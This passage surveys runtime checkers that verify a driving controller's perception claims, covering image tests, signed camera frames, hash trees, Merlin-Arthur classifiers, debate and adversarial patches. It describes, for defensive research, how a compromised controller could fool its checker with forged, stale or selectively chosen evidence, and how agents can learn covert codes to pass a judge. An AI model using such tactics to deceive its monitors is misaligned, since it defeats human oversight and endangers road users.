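The group tried the certificate on openpilot, a driver-assistance system whose lane finder is a neural network with about 26 convolutional and 7 fully connected layers. They replayed recordings from a car that had driven with openpilot, including stretches away from motorways and a rainy night. The checker detected wrong lane lines from openpilot several times. Some of these errors were hard to see in the camera image but obvious from above. Openpilot corrected itself within a few seconds each time.

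They also ran the scheme on the model racecar, with coloured tape as lane markings. Extra strips of tape caused the car's simple lane finder to produce incorrect lines, which the checker rejected every time.

These results show that a simple image test can catch a neural network's mistakes on real roads, but not how often it would miss one. Jackson and colleagues write that the checker was right in most cases, but they give no counts and say the experiments with openpilot were not exhaustive. Wang, who also tested the group's checkers, claims success only in simple scenarios.

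An openpilot certificate took up about 45 kilobytes, nearly all of it the image, and the checker needed 0.18 seconds on a laptop. A car at 30 metres per second travels 5.4 metres in that time. At that speed, the checker could not keep up with ten images a second, but Jackson and colleagues expect optimisation to solve this. Vehicle crops should also be quicker to check, since they contain far fewer pixels than a full image.

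At 325 lines, the program is shorter than the racecar's 1,072-line lane finder but ten times as long as the LiDAR checker. The group had not formally verified it, and describes verification as still tricky, though more feasible than for a neural lane finder.

### Hidden lines, faded lines and false lines

The checker also rejected some correct claims. In some recordings, cars queuing at a traffic light hid the lane lines. In another, the right-hand line was so faded that its correlation fell below the threshold.

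For hidden lines, the group suggests accumulating evidence over several images. For faded lines, they suggest letting the controller choose the thresholds for each image, but they could not try this because the recordings contained no such values. The thresholds determine which pixels turn white, so a controller that could set them freely might choose values that make a tar seam or a wet streak look like paint. The group does not discuss this risk. The checker would need to limit the range of thresholds it accepts.

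Jackson and colleagues add that self-driving cars may require better road markings. Vehicle certificates have no equivalent remedy, because a road authority cannot keep the wheels of every passing car clean.

False lines are more dangerous. The bright line along the barrier in the Tesla incident was a band of sunlight. When the group tested an image from a video of the incident, the claimed lines failed the geometric test. But the group recognised that such a band could pass both tests, so it added the LiDAR points that exposed the raised strip of tape.

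The weakness of that version is the ground estimate, which stays in the trusted base. The controller fits a plane to the LiDAR points by repeated random trials, as in pose fitting, and this method is unreliable on steep or very uneven roads. Moving it into the checker would not be straightforward, because the method is too complex to verify easily and the checker receives only the LiDAR points in the certificate. The group hopes instead to have the controller justify its plane, for example by sending some low-lying points.

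### A wheel test on the same pattern

A wheel test could work in the same way. The checker would use the claim to predict what pattern a crop should contain, then test only for that pattern. The four steps here are a design sketch, and the numbers are calculated, not measured. The example is a car seen side-on as it crosses a junction 15 metres away, because a wheel is hard to see from directly behind. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, the car's 0.65-metre wheels are 52 pixels high in the image.

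To normalise the size, the checker calculates how large the wheel should appear at the claimed distance, then resizes the crop so that a wheel of that size would be 32 pixels high. If the controller claims 18 metres when the true distance is 15, the wheel comes out 38 pixels high and fails the later tests. The checker must do the resizing itself, because a controller that sent resized crops could make a wheel at any distance pass.

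The checker also evens out the lighting by subtracting the crop's average brightness and dividing by its standard deviation. In a nearly black crop, this turns sensor noise into strong contrast, so the checker should reject any crop with too little contrast before this step. Resizing can't restore the detail missing from a distant wheel.

A wheel seen at an angle looks like an ellipse. If its face is turned away from the camera by an angle $\theta$, its width is about $\cos\theta$ times its height, so at 40° a wheel 52 pixels high is about 40 pixels wide. A program searching for an unknown ellipse has to find five numbers: two for the centre, two for the lengths of the axes and one for the tilt. Trying 20 values of each would mean testing 3.2 million ellipses. The checker can instead calculate all five numbers from the claimed pose and test a single ellipse, for example by comparing the brightness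 just inside and just outside it at 32 points.

The boundary between tyre and rim is a better choice than the tyre's outer edge, because the top of a tyre often sits against a dark wheel arch. Wheels with black rims would still fail the test, as would a front wheel steered away from the predicted angle, and barrel ends and round signs could pass it.

**Compare with a template.** The ellipse test uses only the pixels near one edge. To use the rest, the checker can compare the crop with a stored pattern of a dark ring around a lighter disc, squashed to the predicted shape. A common measure is the normalised correlation

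$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(t_i - \bar{t})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}},$$

where $x_i$ and $t_i$ are the pixels of the crop and the template, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{t}$ are their averages. It equals 1 for a perfect match and is near 0 for unrelated patterns. The template should leave out the spokes, which differ between cars and turn as the wheel rolls.

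Movement blurs the image more at night, when exposures are longer. A car crossing at 15 metres per second travels 15 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure, which smears its image over up to 12 pixels at this distance. A 1-millisecond daytime exposure would reduce the smear to about 1 pixel. The template would also match a spare wheel or a photograph of a wheel as well as it matches a wheel on a car.

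**Contrast with the road.** Finally, the checker compares the bottom of the tyre with the strip of image just below it, which should be lighter than the tyre and similar to the road nearby. This would expose many spare wheels and wheels of vehicles carried on transporters, because they have bodywork or empty space below them. The test would often fail on an unlit road. It could also fail in better light, because the car's own shadow darkens the road around its tyres and new or wet asphalt can be as dark as rubber.

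A crop that passes all four steps shows a lighter disc in a dark ring, with the predicted size and shape, on something that looks like road. The safety case must limit its claim to this, which is weaker than "this is a wheel". Two such patterns at the right spacing are much less likely to occur by chance than one, though a photograph of a car would reproduce both.

The tests are even simpler for the lamps and number plate, which are more useful when the car is in front. A lit tail lamp is a red patch that is brighter than its surroundings, and a European plate is a pale rectangle about 4.7 times as wide as it is high. Other objects can pass such simple tests more easily. Roadworks lamps are also red and bright, and a plate 40 metres away is only 3 pixels high and looks like any other pale stripe.

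### Small networks as judges

The alternative to hand-written tests is a small network trained to classify crops by one feature, such as whether they show a wheel. It could learn to recognise the black rims and half-hidden tyres that a template misses. With a grey crop of 32 by 32 pixels as input and one hidden layer of 32 units, the network needs only about 33,000 weights, but experiments are needed to find out whether one this small would be accurate enough.

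Specialised networks have been tested in research on phantoms, which are flat images that driving software mistakes for real objects. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) showed that phantoms could deceive two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Tesla Model X's and the Mobileye 630. The Tesla braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road. The researchers' project page also shows a projected picture of a car that the Tesla detected as real. They suspect that Tesla's software treats such images as real as a precaution, even when radar and ultrasonic sensors detect nothing.

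Their countermeasure, GhostBusters, is a "committee of experts" that judges road signs. Each of four small networks examines a different aspect:

- *Surface.* The network receives the crop in colour and judges whether a sign could have that texture. A sign projected onto a wall may show bricks.
- *Light.* The network receives only the brightness of the pixels, because a projected sign gives off more light than a real one reflects.
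- *Context.* The network receives the surroundings with the sign blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- *Depth.* The network receives the apparent movement of the scene between images, which differs between flat and solid objects.

The committee uses another network to combine its members' results. It detected 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting a real sign, while a single network trained for the same task detected 97.6%, also with no false alarms. The whole committee has about a million weights and takes 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a graphics processor.

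The figures come from a narrow test. The researchers recorded the real signs at night and the phantoms on nine surfaces, and took the training and test images from the same recordings. The test set had 5,108 images. Even if all of them had shown real signs and none had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 1,700 images, or one every three minutes at ten images a second.

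The method would also be less effective against the half-size picture of a car on the back of a van. A printed picture reflects light normally, so the light network would have little to detect, and a smooth van door would not distort the picture's surface. The depth network would have difficulty distinguishing the picture from a real car 40 metres away, because the parts of the real car also move almost as if the car were flat. The context network might detect the van around the picture, but nobody trained it to do so.

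The committee does show a useful design principle, limiting what each network receives. A convincing sign can't influence the context network because the sign is missing from its input. An engineer can confirm this by checking how the parts connect, without proving anything about the weights. Similarly, the keypoint network for racing cars apparently inferred a hidden wheel from the rest of the car, which a network that receives only a small crop cannot do.

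But training a second network separately does not make its errors independent of the detector's. *PHANTOM* (2025) reports that artificial objects deceived detectors of several designs, and attributes this to similarities in how the detectors extract image features. A wheel network might therefore accept a false object that misled the detector.

### What a proof about a small network covers

Formal verification of a network usually starts with a property that a solver can test. A common one is that small changes to an image do not change the answer. For a crop $x$ that shows a wheel, the designer might require

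$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad s(x') \ge \tau,$$

where $x'$ is any altered version of the crop, $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed in a pixel, $s$ is the network's score and $\tau$ is the pass mark. For a crop without a wheel, the score would have to stay below $\tau$.

For a simple template test, it is easy to prove how much small pixel changes can affect the score. Suppose the score is the average brightness of the rim minus that of the tyre. If no pixel changes by more than 5 grey levels, neither average changes by more than 5, so the score changes by at most 10. A crop that scores 40 will still score at least 30 after any such change, so it will pass a threshold of 25.

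A network is harder because many of its units are ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Each unit whose input could have either sign doubles the number of cases, so 50 such units give $2^{50}$ cases, or about $10^{15}$. Solvers can rule out many cases at once, but Jackson and colleagues name network size and ReLUs as the main obstacles. They wrote in 2021 that the methods were promising but had not yet been demonstrated on industrial-scale applications. A network with a few dozen units should be much easier to handle.

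Even a complete proof of this property covers only small changes to the chosen test crops. A grey crop of 32 by 32 pixels can take about $10^{2466}$ forms, and proofs for 10,000 crops would not cover a wheel that resembles none of them. They also would not cover a shadow that darkens half the pixels by 50 grey levels, which is far outside the proven range. Nor does the property guarantee a correct answer, since a network that mistakes a barrel for a wheel may keep doing so after every small change. A wheel, like a car, has no written specification against which to prove the network correct.

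One way to cover larger changes is to use a generator, a program that draws images from a few numbers such as viewing angle, distance and brightness. A solver can then consider every combination of these numbers within a range. The proof applies only to the generator's images, so the designer still needs experiments to show that real camera images are similar enough to them.

A designer can avoid depending on such proofs by requiring each crop to pass both the hand-written tests and the network. A faulty network can then cause extra false rejections, but it cannot make the checker accept anything that the tests would reject. The safety case could rely on what the simple tests establish, and claiming any further benefit from the network would require measured error rates.

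### Checks that do not examine crops

Some recent monitors look instead for missed objects, for which a controller sends no crop. *TRIM* (2026) summarises the intermediate outputs of a LiDAR detector over successive scans and looks for signs that the detector is missing an object or is about to miss one. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, it outperformed a similar monitor that used one scan at a time. Its evidence comes from inside the detector, so it cannot replace a test of the image.

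*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) also deals only with missed objects, in a safety case for a camera detector on a car approaching a stopped car. The tracking software drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash, so a monitor has to react within 14 images.

*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) describes a radar check that is much closer to the wheel proposal. The check takes the position, size and heading that an AI system has predicted for a vehicle and uses a physical model to calculate the radar reflections that such a vehicle should produce. It then compares these calculated reflections with the measured ones using the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far the points of one set would have to move to match the other.

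This method also compares the sensor data with a prediction based on the claim, but the checker does not have to recognise anything in an image. However, the trusted base would have to include the radar and the model of how vehicles reflect its signals. A picture of a car on the back of a van should fail the test, because the echoes would come from the van, at half the claimed distance.

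## Preventing forged, outdated and selectively chosen evidence

The image tests rely on the crop showing what the camera can see now and on the main controller choosing it fairly. The controller can undermine the tests by sending pixels that the camera never recorded, genuine pixels that are out of date, or genuine, current pixels that give a false impression. Cryptographic signatures and timestamps deal with forgery and old data respectively, but selective choice is much harder to prevent because the chosen pixels pass both checks.

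These problems can occur without an attacker. An image buffer that has stopped updating will keep supplying old frames, and a detector that is wrong about a vehicle will tend to select crops that fit its error.

### Signed and dated frames

Jackson and colleagues added signatures and timestamps to their lane-line certificate and tested them in simulation. At startup, the simulated camera creates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the checker over a one-time connection. The camera signs every image and its timestamp with the private key. The checker can use the public key to confirm that nobody has altered the image or timestamp, but not to create signatures.

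The checker accepts an image only if its timestamp is newer than any it has already received and at most 0.8 seconds old. If no certificate arrives for 0.8 seconds, the checker orders the car to stop. To test the system, the group wrote four malicious controllers:

- The first proposed wrong lane lines, which the comparison with the image should expose.
- The second altered the image or its timestamp, so the signature no longer matched.
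- The third sent old images, which break the timestamp rule.
- The fourth sent nothing, which sets off the timer.

The checker detected all four attacks. They were simple, and the "camera" was a program that picked dashcam images at random. The tests show that the protocol works as intended, but not how well it would resist a skilled attacker.

Signatures do not help if the controller can change the checker's code or memory. The group therefore ran the camera, controller, checker and actuators in separate Docker containers, which are isolated environments on one computer, and gave each permitted connection its own network. Containers share the host computer's operating-system kernel, so the kernel must also be trusted. The group considered stronger isolation, such as virtual machines or separate hardware, but chose Docker for its performance and portability. A production car would probably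 need separate hardware.

The 0.8-second limit is generous for a claim about a vehicle. Richmond suggests that such limits can be fairly relaxed because a car's surroundings don't usually change very quickly, which is reasonable for lane lines. But a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle covers 16 metres in 0.8 seconds, so a gap that was 60 metres when the camera recorded it may now be 44. The checker has the car's speed and the age of the image, so it can subtract this distance before calculating whether the car can stop. An oncoming vehicle would need a larger allowance.

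The two time limits can also add up. The checker may accept an image that is already 0.8 seconds old and then wait another 0.8 seconds for the next certificate. If the car continues the last approved action while the checker waits, it is relying on an image up to 1.6 seconds old. A car at 30 metres per second travels 48 metres in that time. Starting the timer from the image's timestamp instead of the certificate's arrival would bring the limit back to 0.8 seconds.

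All of this depends on the camera and the checker using the same time. Richmond assumes synchronised clocks or a single shared clock, so the clocks are also part of the trusted base.

### What signing costs

Richmond and three other students timed four signature schemes on simulated LiDAR data, using a 2017 laptop. The simplest is a hash with a shared secret. A hash function turns any data into a short string, in such a way that nobody can find different data that give the same string. For a point $p$ recorded at time $t$, the sensor sends

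$$\bigl(t,\; p,\; H(p \,\|\, t \,\|\, s)\bigr),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ joins pieces of data together and $s$ is a secret that only the sensor and the checker know. The checker repeats the calculation and compares the results. The other three schemes use a private and a public key.

| Scheme | Sign 100 points | Sign and verify 100 points | Sign 25,000 points (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
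| Hash with shared secret | 0.6 ms | 1.4 ms | 0.16 s |
| Ed25519 | 5.6 ms | 18.1 ms | 1.4 s |
| Hashed RSA | 501.8 ms | 506.1 ms | 125 s |
| DSS | 296.9 ms | 805.5 ms | 74 s |

The group's LiDAR scanner completes a scan of more than 25,000 points every 50 milliseconds. The sensor signs each point separately, before the controller selects which ones to use, so it would have to sign the whole scan. The last column scales up the measured signing times to a full scan, and by that estimate even the shared secret is about three times too slow. Richmond concluded that the shared secret and Ed25519 were both fast enough, but she tested only 100 points, because an average certificate contains about 70. Dedicated hardware would be faster than a laptop, but needing fewer signatures would be better.

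With a camera, one signature can cover a whole frame. Even RSA takes only about 5 milliseconds to sign and verify a message of this size, so speed is no longer a reason to prefer a shared secret. Public-key schemes also have a security advantage, because an attacker who extracts the public key from the checker can't use it to forge sensor data, as they could with a shared secret.

### Why a signed frame does not authenticate a crop

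The camera signs a frame by hashing all the pixels in it and signing the hash. To verify the signature, the checker needs every pixel so that it can recalculate the hash. If the controller sends only a crop, the checker cannot confirm that the crop came from the signed frame. The lane-line certificate avoids this problem by including the whole image.

A vehicle certificate could do the same, but an uncompressed frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes up 6.2 megabytes. The alternative is to sign the frame in a way that lets the checker verify pieces of it. A standard method is a hash tree, which would work like this for crops:

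1. The camera divides the frame into tiles of 40 by 40 pixels, 48 across and 27 down, which makes 1,296. It hashes each tile together with its row and column numbers.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash is left. This takes another 1,295 hashes, for a total of 2,591.
3. It signs the final hash together with the timestamp.
4. The controller sends the tiles it has chosen. With each tile it sends up to 11 other hashes, which are the ones the checker needs to work its way from that tile to the final hash.
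5. The checker recalculates the final hash and compares it with the signed one.

Changing one pixel changes the tile's hash and every hash above it. The row and column numbers prevent the controller from presenting a genuine wheel from one part of the image as if it were in another.

The joining steps add only about 1% to the data the camera has to hash. If the camera instead signed each tile separately with Ed25519, at the speed Richmond measured, signing would take 72 of the 100 milliseconds available for each frame at ten frames a second.

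A 40-pixel crop not aligned with the grid can overlap four tiles, so six crops may require 24 tiles. The tiles and their hashes total 124 kilobytes, or 2% of the frame's size. The checker calculates at most 288 hashes and verifies one signature.

Jackson and colleagues mention a different arrangement, in which the checker has its own sensor and the certificate contains only the coordinates of the places to check. They describe this for LiDAR. With a camera, the controller would send a frame number and the corners of six rectangles, and the checker would read the pixels itself.

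| | Whole signed frame | Hash tree | Coordinates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image data in certificate | 6.2 MB | Up to 124 kB | About 50 bytes |
| Extra work for the camera | One hash of the whole frame, one signature | 2,591 hashes, one signature | None |
| Extra work for the checker | One hash of the whole frame, one verification | Up to 288 hashes, one verification | Receive and store every frame |
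| Added to the trusted base | Signing and verification code | The same, plus the code for the tree | Camera link and its driver software |

Sending coordinates is probably the better choice if the checker can be cabled directly to the camera. This method needs no cryptography, and the checker can timestamp each frame with its own clock. The checker must keep recent frames until the controller refers to them, but at ten frames a second, 0.8 seconds of video takes up only about 50 megabytes. The hash tree makes more sense if all camera data has to pass through the controller, although it requires a camera that can compute the hashes.

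If the checker has a separate camera, it must allow for the different viewpoint. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels and cameras 0.2 metres apart, part of a vehicle 40 metres away shifts by 6 pixels between the two images. The shift depends on the true distance, so the checker could distinguish a real car at 40 metres from a half-size picture of one placed at 20 metres, which would shift by 12 pixels.

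### Genuine pixels that mislead

Signatures and timestamps don't help when the controller leaves out evidence that contradicts its claim. Jackson and colleagues give the example of the trailer of pipes, where genuine LiDAR points overstate the distance. In the patent application, they admit that certified control makes this problem worse in one respect, because a compromised controller could look for opportunities to build misleading certificates from genuine data. They suspect that the attack would have little effect, which may be true for LiDAR certificates that have to cover the whole lane, but wheel crops don't have to.

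The equivalent for a camera is a car being carried by a lorry. For example, the car might be at the front of the lorry's deck, 40 metres from the camera, while the lorry's tail is only 30 metres away. The controller sends crops of the carried car's lamps, number plate and tyres, along with its correct model and distance. Everything in the certificate is genuine, but the car behind would hit the lorry 10 metres sooner than the certificate implies.

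The checker could require the claimed pose to put the tyres on the road. If the deck is 1 metre high, the tyres appear 12 pixels below the horizon instead of 42, so a checker that assumes a flat road will reject the certificate. But a car standing on a road that rises 1 metre over 40 metres, a slope of only 2.5%, would appear in the same place. The checker therefore needs independent evidence of the slope.

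A controller's evidence can also be misleading if it mislabels a real part of the vehicle. Suppose a car has tail lamps 1.4 metres apart and a fog lamp 1.05 metres from the left one. At 40 metres, the left lamp and the fog lamp are 31.5 pixels apart in the image. If the controller reports the fog lamp as the right tail lamp, the calculated distance is 53 metres instead of 40.

A fixed list of required parts would make this harder, because the number plate would then be off-centre between the supposed tail lamps. Letting the controller choose the parts also weakens the test statistically. If the checker accepts any three parts out of ten, the controller has 120 sets to choose from. If each set has a 1 in 1,000 chance of supporting a wrong claim by accident, a controller that tries them all could succeed up to 12% of the time.

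Richmond applied the same remedy to the ground estimate in the combined camera and LiDAR certificate. Her thesis describes an early design in which the controller must justify its estimate with two sets of LiDAR points. One set must come from the scanner's lowest row, where the beams should hit the road, and the other must form a dense patch on the claimed plane. A false plane therefore has to pass through most of the points in the lowest row and through a real flat surface somewhere else. Richmond gives the example of a truck carrying a billboard slanted at exactly the right angle. She thinks this is unlikely to last more than a moment, and suggests that the checker could reject any ground plane that differs radically from earlier ones.

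In a test of the design on a single recorded scan, the checker accepted a valid justification in about a millisecond and rejected two invalid ones, but the controller sometimes took more than 20 seconds to produce its evidence.

### Merlin, Arthur and Morgana

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents a mathematical theory of how far to trust a judge who sees only what someone else has selected. It uses a game with three players. Arthur, a classifier, sees a small part of an image and must name the image's class or answer "don't know". Merlin selects parts that help Arthur answer correctly, while Morgana selects parts of the same image that might lead him to the wrong answer. Arthur does not know which of them selected the part he sees.

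Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can cheat by learning a code. In an example from the paper, sea and sky each appear as often in pictures of boats as in pictures of islands, so neither feature is evidence of the class. Merlin can still show sea for every boat and sky for every island, and Arthur will always be right. Morgana can exploit this code by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat, which leads him to answer "island". Arthur then has to stop accepting sea and sky as evidence, and Merlin has to find features that distinguish the classes.

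*Completeness* is the probability that Arthur is right when Merlin selects the evidence, and *soundness* is the probability that Morgana fails to make him name the wrong class. For a checker, low completeness means false rejections and low soundness means false acceptances. Developers can measure both probabilities on test images.

The main theorem turns these measurements into a limit on how informative Merlin's selections are. Their average precision, $\mathrm{Pr}(M)$, is the chance that another image containing the selected feature belongs to the same class. If the completeness and soundness errors are at most $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$ in each class, then

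$$\mathrm{Pr}(M) \;\ge\; 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{q}{1 - \epsilon_c + q/B}, \qquad \text{where } q = \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}.$$

$B$ is the ratio of the more common class to the rarer one. $\alpha$ compares Morgana's skill with Merlin's, and is close to 1 if she finds a convincing feature about as often as he does when one exists. $\kappa$ is the *asymmetric feature correlation*, which is large when a set of features is spread over many images of one class but concentrated in a few images of the other.

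Wheels could well be crowded in this way. Wheels on the road appear in thousands of ordinary traffic images, while a single picture of a loaded transporter may contain twenty that are not on the road. Morgana can then fool Arthur in only a few images, so the measured soundness is very high, but any particular crop of a wheel may be weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

The guaranteed precision can fall sharply as $\kappa$ grows. With $\epsilon_c$ at 5%, $\epsilon_s$ at 1%, and $B$ and $\alpha$ both 1, the theorem guarantees a precision of 94% if $\kappa$ is 1, 85% if it is 10 and 44% if it is 100. If Morgana succeeds a tenth as often as Merlin, the guarantee weakens as much as it would with a tenfold increase in $\kappa$.

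Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm whether a given dataset has a small $\kappa$. They prove only that $\kappa$ is no larger than the number of features an image can contain. A full-size frame contains almost 2 million different crops of 40 by 40 pixels. If $\kappa$ were that high, the loss from unsoundness would stay within one percentage point only if Morgana succeeded in fewer than one image in 200 million. The true value may be far smaller, but nobody knows how to calculate it for road scenes.

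The experiments were small. On pairs of handwritten digits (2 against 4, and 6 against 9), the measured precision was always above the calculated lower limit, though that limit became very loose when Merlin could show only a few pixels. In an experiment with census records, the researchers trained Arthur to accept only men while penalising Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin learned to convey it in code, by showing education for men and working hours for women. When the training also required good soundness, he revealed the person's sex openly. Under a heavier penalty he failed to convey it, and accuracy fell to 45%.

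If a checker uses a small network to judge crops, and developers train that network together with the controller, the two may develop a code in which a crop of kerb means "car". Training them against an adversary would discourage this. For testing, developers also need an adversarial program that searches each test image for crops that would get a false claim accepted. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor could use its own Morgana in the same way, but note that the result depends on that Morgana being as capable as Merlin.

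The theory covers two classes, with one correct answer for each image, whereas a distance claim can be wrong by any amount. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the game from pixels to encodings of concepts, which are closer to named vehicle parts. However, the guarantees it builds on still cover only two classes.

### Debate over a few pixels

In the Merlin-Arthur game, Arthur judges each selection separately. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes letting the judge hear both sides together. Two AI agents each state an answer, then take turns presenting evidence, and the judge decides which agent wins. The proposal depends on it being harder to tell a lie than to refute one.

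"AI Safety via Debate" tested a simple version of debate on images of handwritten digits. The agents could each reveal one pixel at a time, and the judge was a classifier that saw only the revealed pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if the debaters cannot fake the evidence they reveal. In a car, signed image tiles would meet this condition. A second program could then argue against the controller. For example, if the controller presented a crop of the car carried on the lorry, the opponent could respond with a crop of the lorry's tail. If the checker allows the opponent only to block certificates, a faulty opponent cannot cause a false acceptance, though it can cause needless braking. We found no such system for driving.

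The digit results don't transfer to roads. At ten images a second, a judge with 88.9% accuracy would make about one mistake a second. A digit image also contains a single object on a blank background. Finally, an opponent cannot refute a claim by showing an obstacle that the opponent has also failed to detect.

A checker can be highly accurate even when the revealed pixels are poor evidence. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a set of images in which every individual feature is equally common in both classes. If Arthur sees Merlin's and Morgana's selections together, he and Merlin can use a rule that always gives the right answer, whatever Morgana shows. If he has to judge each selection separately, their best strategy still has completeness and soundness errors of one third. A checker should therefore have a meaningful test for each crop, in addition to any test that combines them.

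According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík followed the digit experiment by using debate to train an image classifier. More recent work has moved away from images. Buhl's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out an argument that an AI research agent trained through debate is safe. One of its four main claims is that the setting can tolerate some errors, a claim that is much harder to defend for a car on a motorway.

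### Adversarial patches

An attacker can also change what the camera sees without altering the software. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed, usually by computer optimisation, to make a neural network give a wrong output. Signatures do not protect against this, because the camera really did record the pattern. Richmond explicitly excludes physical attacks from the attacks her signatures are meant to prevent.

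Evidence based on vehicle parts can't expose a patch that hides a car from the detector, just as it can't expose any other missed vehicle. Only evidence that the path is clear could do that. A patch that makes the detector report a nonexistent car is easier to catch, because the controller has to find lamps and a number plate in a pattern that may not look like anything to a person. To get past the checker, the attacker in effect has to draw a car, with those parts at the right size and spacing.

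Part-based checks also limit how much damage a small patch can do, provided that each test receives only its own crop. Suppose the certificate contains $n$ crops, at least $k$ must pass, and the patch overlaps at most $m$. The patch can change at most $m$ results. It can cause a false acceptance only if at least $k - m$ of the other crops pass, and it cannot cause a false rejection if the other $n - m$ crops all pass and $n - m$ is at least $k$. A network that receives the whole image has no such limit, since a patch in one corner can affect its entire output.

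When five of six crops must pass, a patch that overlaps only one crop cannot block a good certificate, and it can complete a false one only if four other crops already pass. A sticker 0.3 metres wide spans 9 pixels at 40 metres, slightly less than the 10-pixel gap between a car's number plate and each tail lamp, so it could not overlap both the plate and a lamp. This requirement helps much less against someone who only wants the cars behind to brake, because they need only enough tape to cover the number plate and one lamp, not an optimised pattern.

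## Combining the checks and measuring their errors

The checker has to combine the results for each crop in a certificate into one decision. A strict rule lets fewer wrong claims through but causes more needless braking. The benefit of extra checks also depends on whether they fail on the same images, which is harder to measure than the error rate of a single check.

### Rules for accepting a certificate

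Suppose a car crosses a junction side-on, and the certificate contains crops of six parts, including both wheels. Each check passes 95% of the time when the claim is right and the part is visible, and 10% of the time when the claim is wrong. These rates are invented for illustration, and the table assumes the six results are independent.

| Passes required | Wrong claims accepted | Right claims rejected, all parts visible | Right claims rejected, one wheel hidden |
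|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 1 in 1,000,000 | 26.5% | 100% |
| Five of six | 1 in 18,000 | 3.3% | 22.6% |
| Four of six | 1 in 790 | 0.2% | 2.3% |

If a cyclist hides the front wheel, the strictest rule rejects every certificate until the wheel reappears. Requiring only four checks to pass largely solves that problem, but the checker then accepts over 1,000 times as many wrong claims.

A wheel hidden behind a cyclist is much weaker evidence against the claim than a clear view showing no wheel where one should be, but counting passes treats both as failed checks. A checker can distinguish the two cases with likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the claim is right, divided by its probability if the claim is wrong. For a pass on one of the other five parts, it is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. The checker multiplies the ratios and accepts the certificate if the product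 reaches a threshold.

If only the front wheel can be hidden and the other five checks have passed, the product is $9.5^5$, or about 77,400, before the checker considers the wheel.

| Result for the front wheel | Probability if claim is right | Probability if claim is wrong | Ratio | Product for all six parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 85% | 10% | 8.5 | 658,000 |
| Hidden | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 19,300 |
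| Fail | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 7,700 |

With a threshold of 10,000, the checker accepts the car with the hidden wheel and rejects the one whose wheel is missing from a clear view. The threshold also limits the probability of accepting a wrong claim to at most 1 in 10,000. This is because every combination of results that the checker accepts is at least 10,000 times as likely under a right claim as under a wrong one, and the total probability of these combinations under a right claim is at most 1.

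That limit is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. A faulty controller that reports a nonexistent car may describe every missing wheel as hidden. If 90% of wrong claims described a wheel as hidden, the ratio would be 0.11 and the product about 8,600, so the checker should reject the certificate. The designer can't know this percentage in advance, so it would be better to require an image crop of whatever is hiding the wheel.

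### Learning the weights

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this kind for road signs. A main network classifies the sign, and auxiliary models detect features such as its shape, colour and content. Logical rules connect the two. Finding a feature that is sufficient for a given sign supports the main network's answer, and the absence of a necessary feature counts against it. For example, a stop sign must be an octagon, so classifying a rectangular sign as a stop sign breaks a rule.

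The system learns a weight for each model from training data. In the accompanying theory, an auxiliary model's weight is at least

$$\ln\frac{\alpha(1-\epsilon)}{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is how often it reports a feature that should be there and $\epsilon$ is how often it reports one that should not, for a feature that is sufficient for the sign. This is the logarithm of the ratio for a pass divided by the ratio for a failure. With the 95% and 10% used above, it is about 5.1. Gürel and colleagues use each model's worst rates across normal and attacked images, so a model that an attack can easily fool gets little weight.

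In a test with physical attacks on stop signs, the main network alone recognised 5% of the attacked signs, and the combined system recognised 87.5%. Both recognised every unaltered sign. When the main network had already been trained to resist such attacks, the combined system raised recognition of attacked signs from 90% to 100%. All the percentages in this test are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that it used about 40 images. The attacks targeted only the main network, not the auxiliary models, so the rules look stronger than they would against an attack on the whole system.

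Gürel and colleagues also prove that accuracy approaches 100% as the number of auxiliary models grows. In a simplified case with $n$ models of each kind, accuracy is at least $1 - e^{-2n(\alpha-\epsilon)^2}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\epsilon$ is 0.3, this lower bound is 97.3% with five models of each kind and 99.9% with ten. The proof assumes that the models make independent errors given the true sign and whether there is an attack. Vehicle crops are unlikely to meet that condition. For example, fog that hides every part of a car would make all the part checks fail together, so adding more of them would not help.

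### Checks that fail together

If two checks each wrongly accept a fraction $p$ of bad certificates, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the fraction that both accept is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If $p$ is 1%, two independent checks both accept 0.01% of bad certificates. If $\rho$ is 0.1, meaning the checks share roughly a tenth of their failures, they both accept about 0.11%, or 11 times as many.

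The checks on a vehicle certificate share many sources of error. All the crops come from one camera, so a calibration error shifts every part. They also come from one frame, so motion blur or low sun can affect them all. One controller chooses the crops and names the parts, and every predicted position follows from its single claimed pose.

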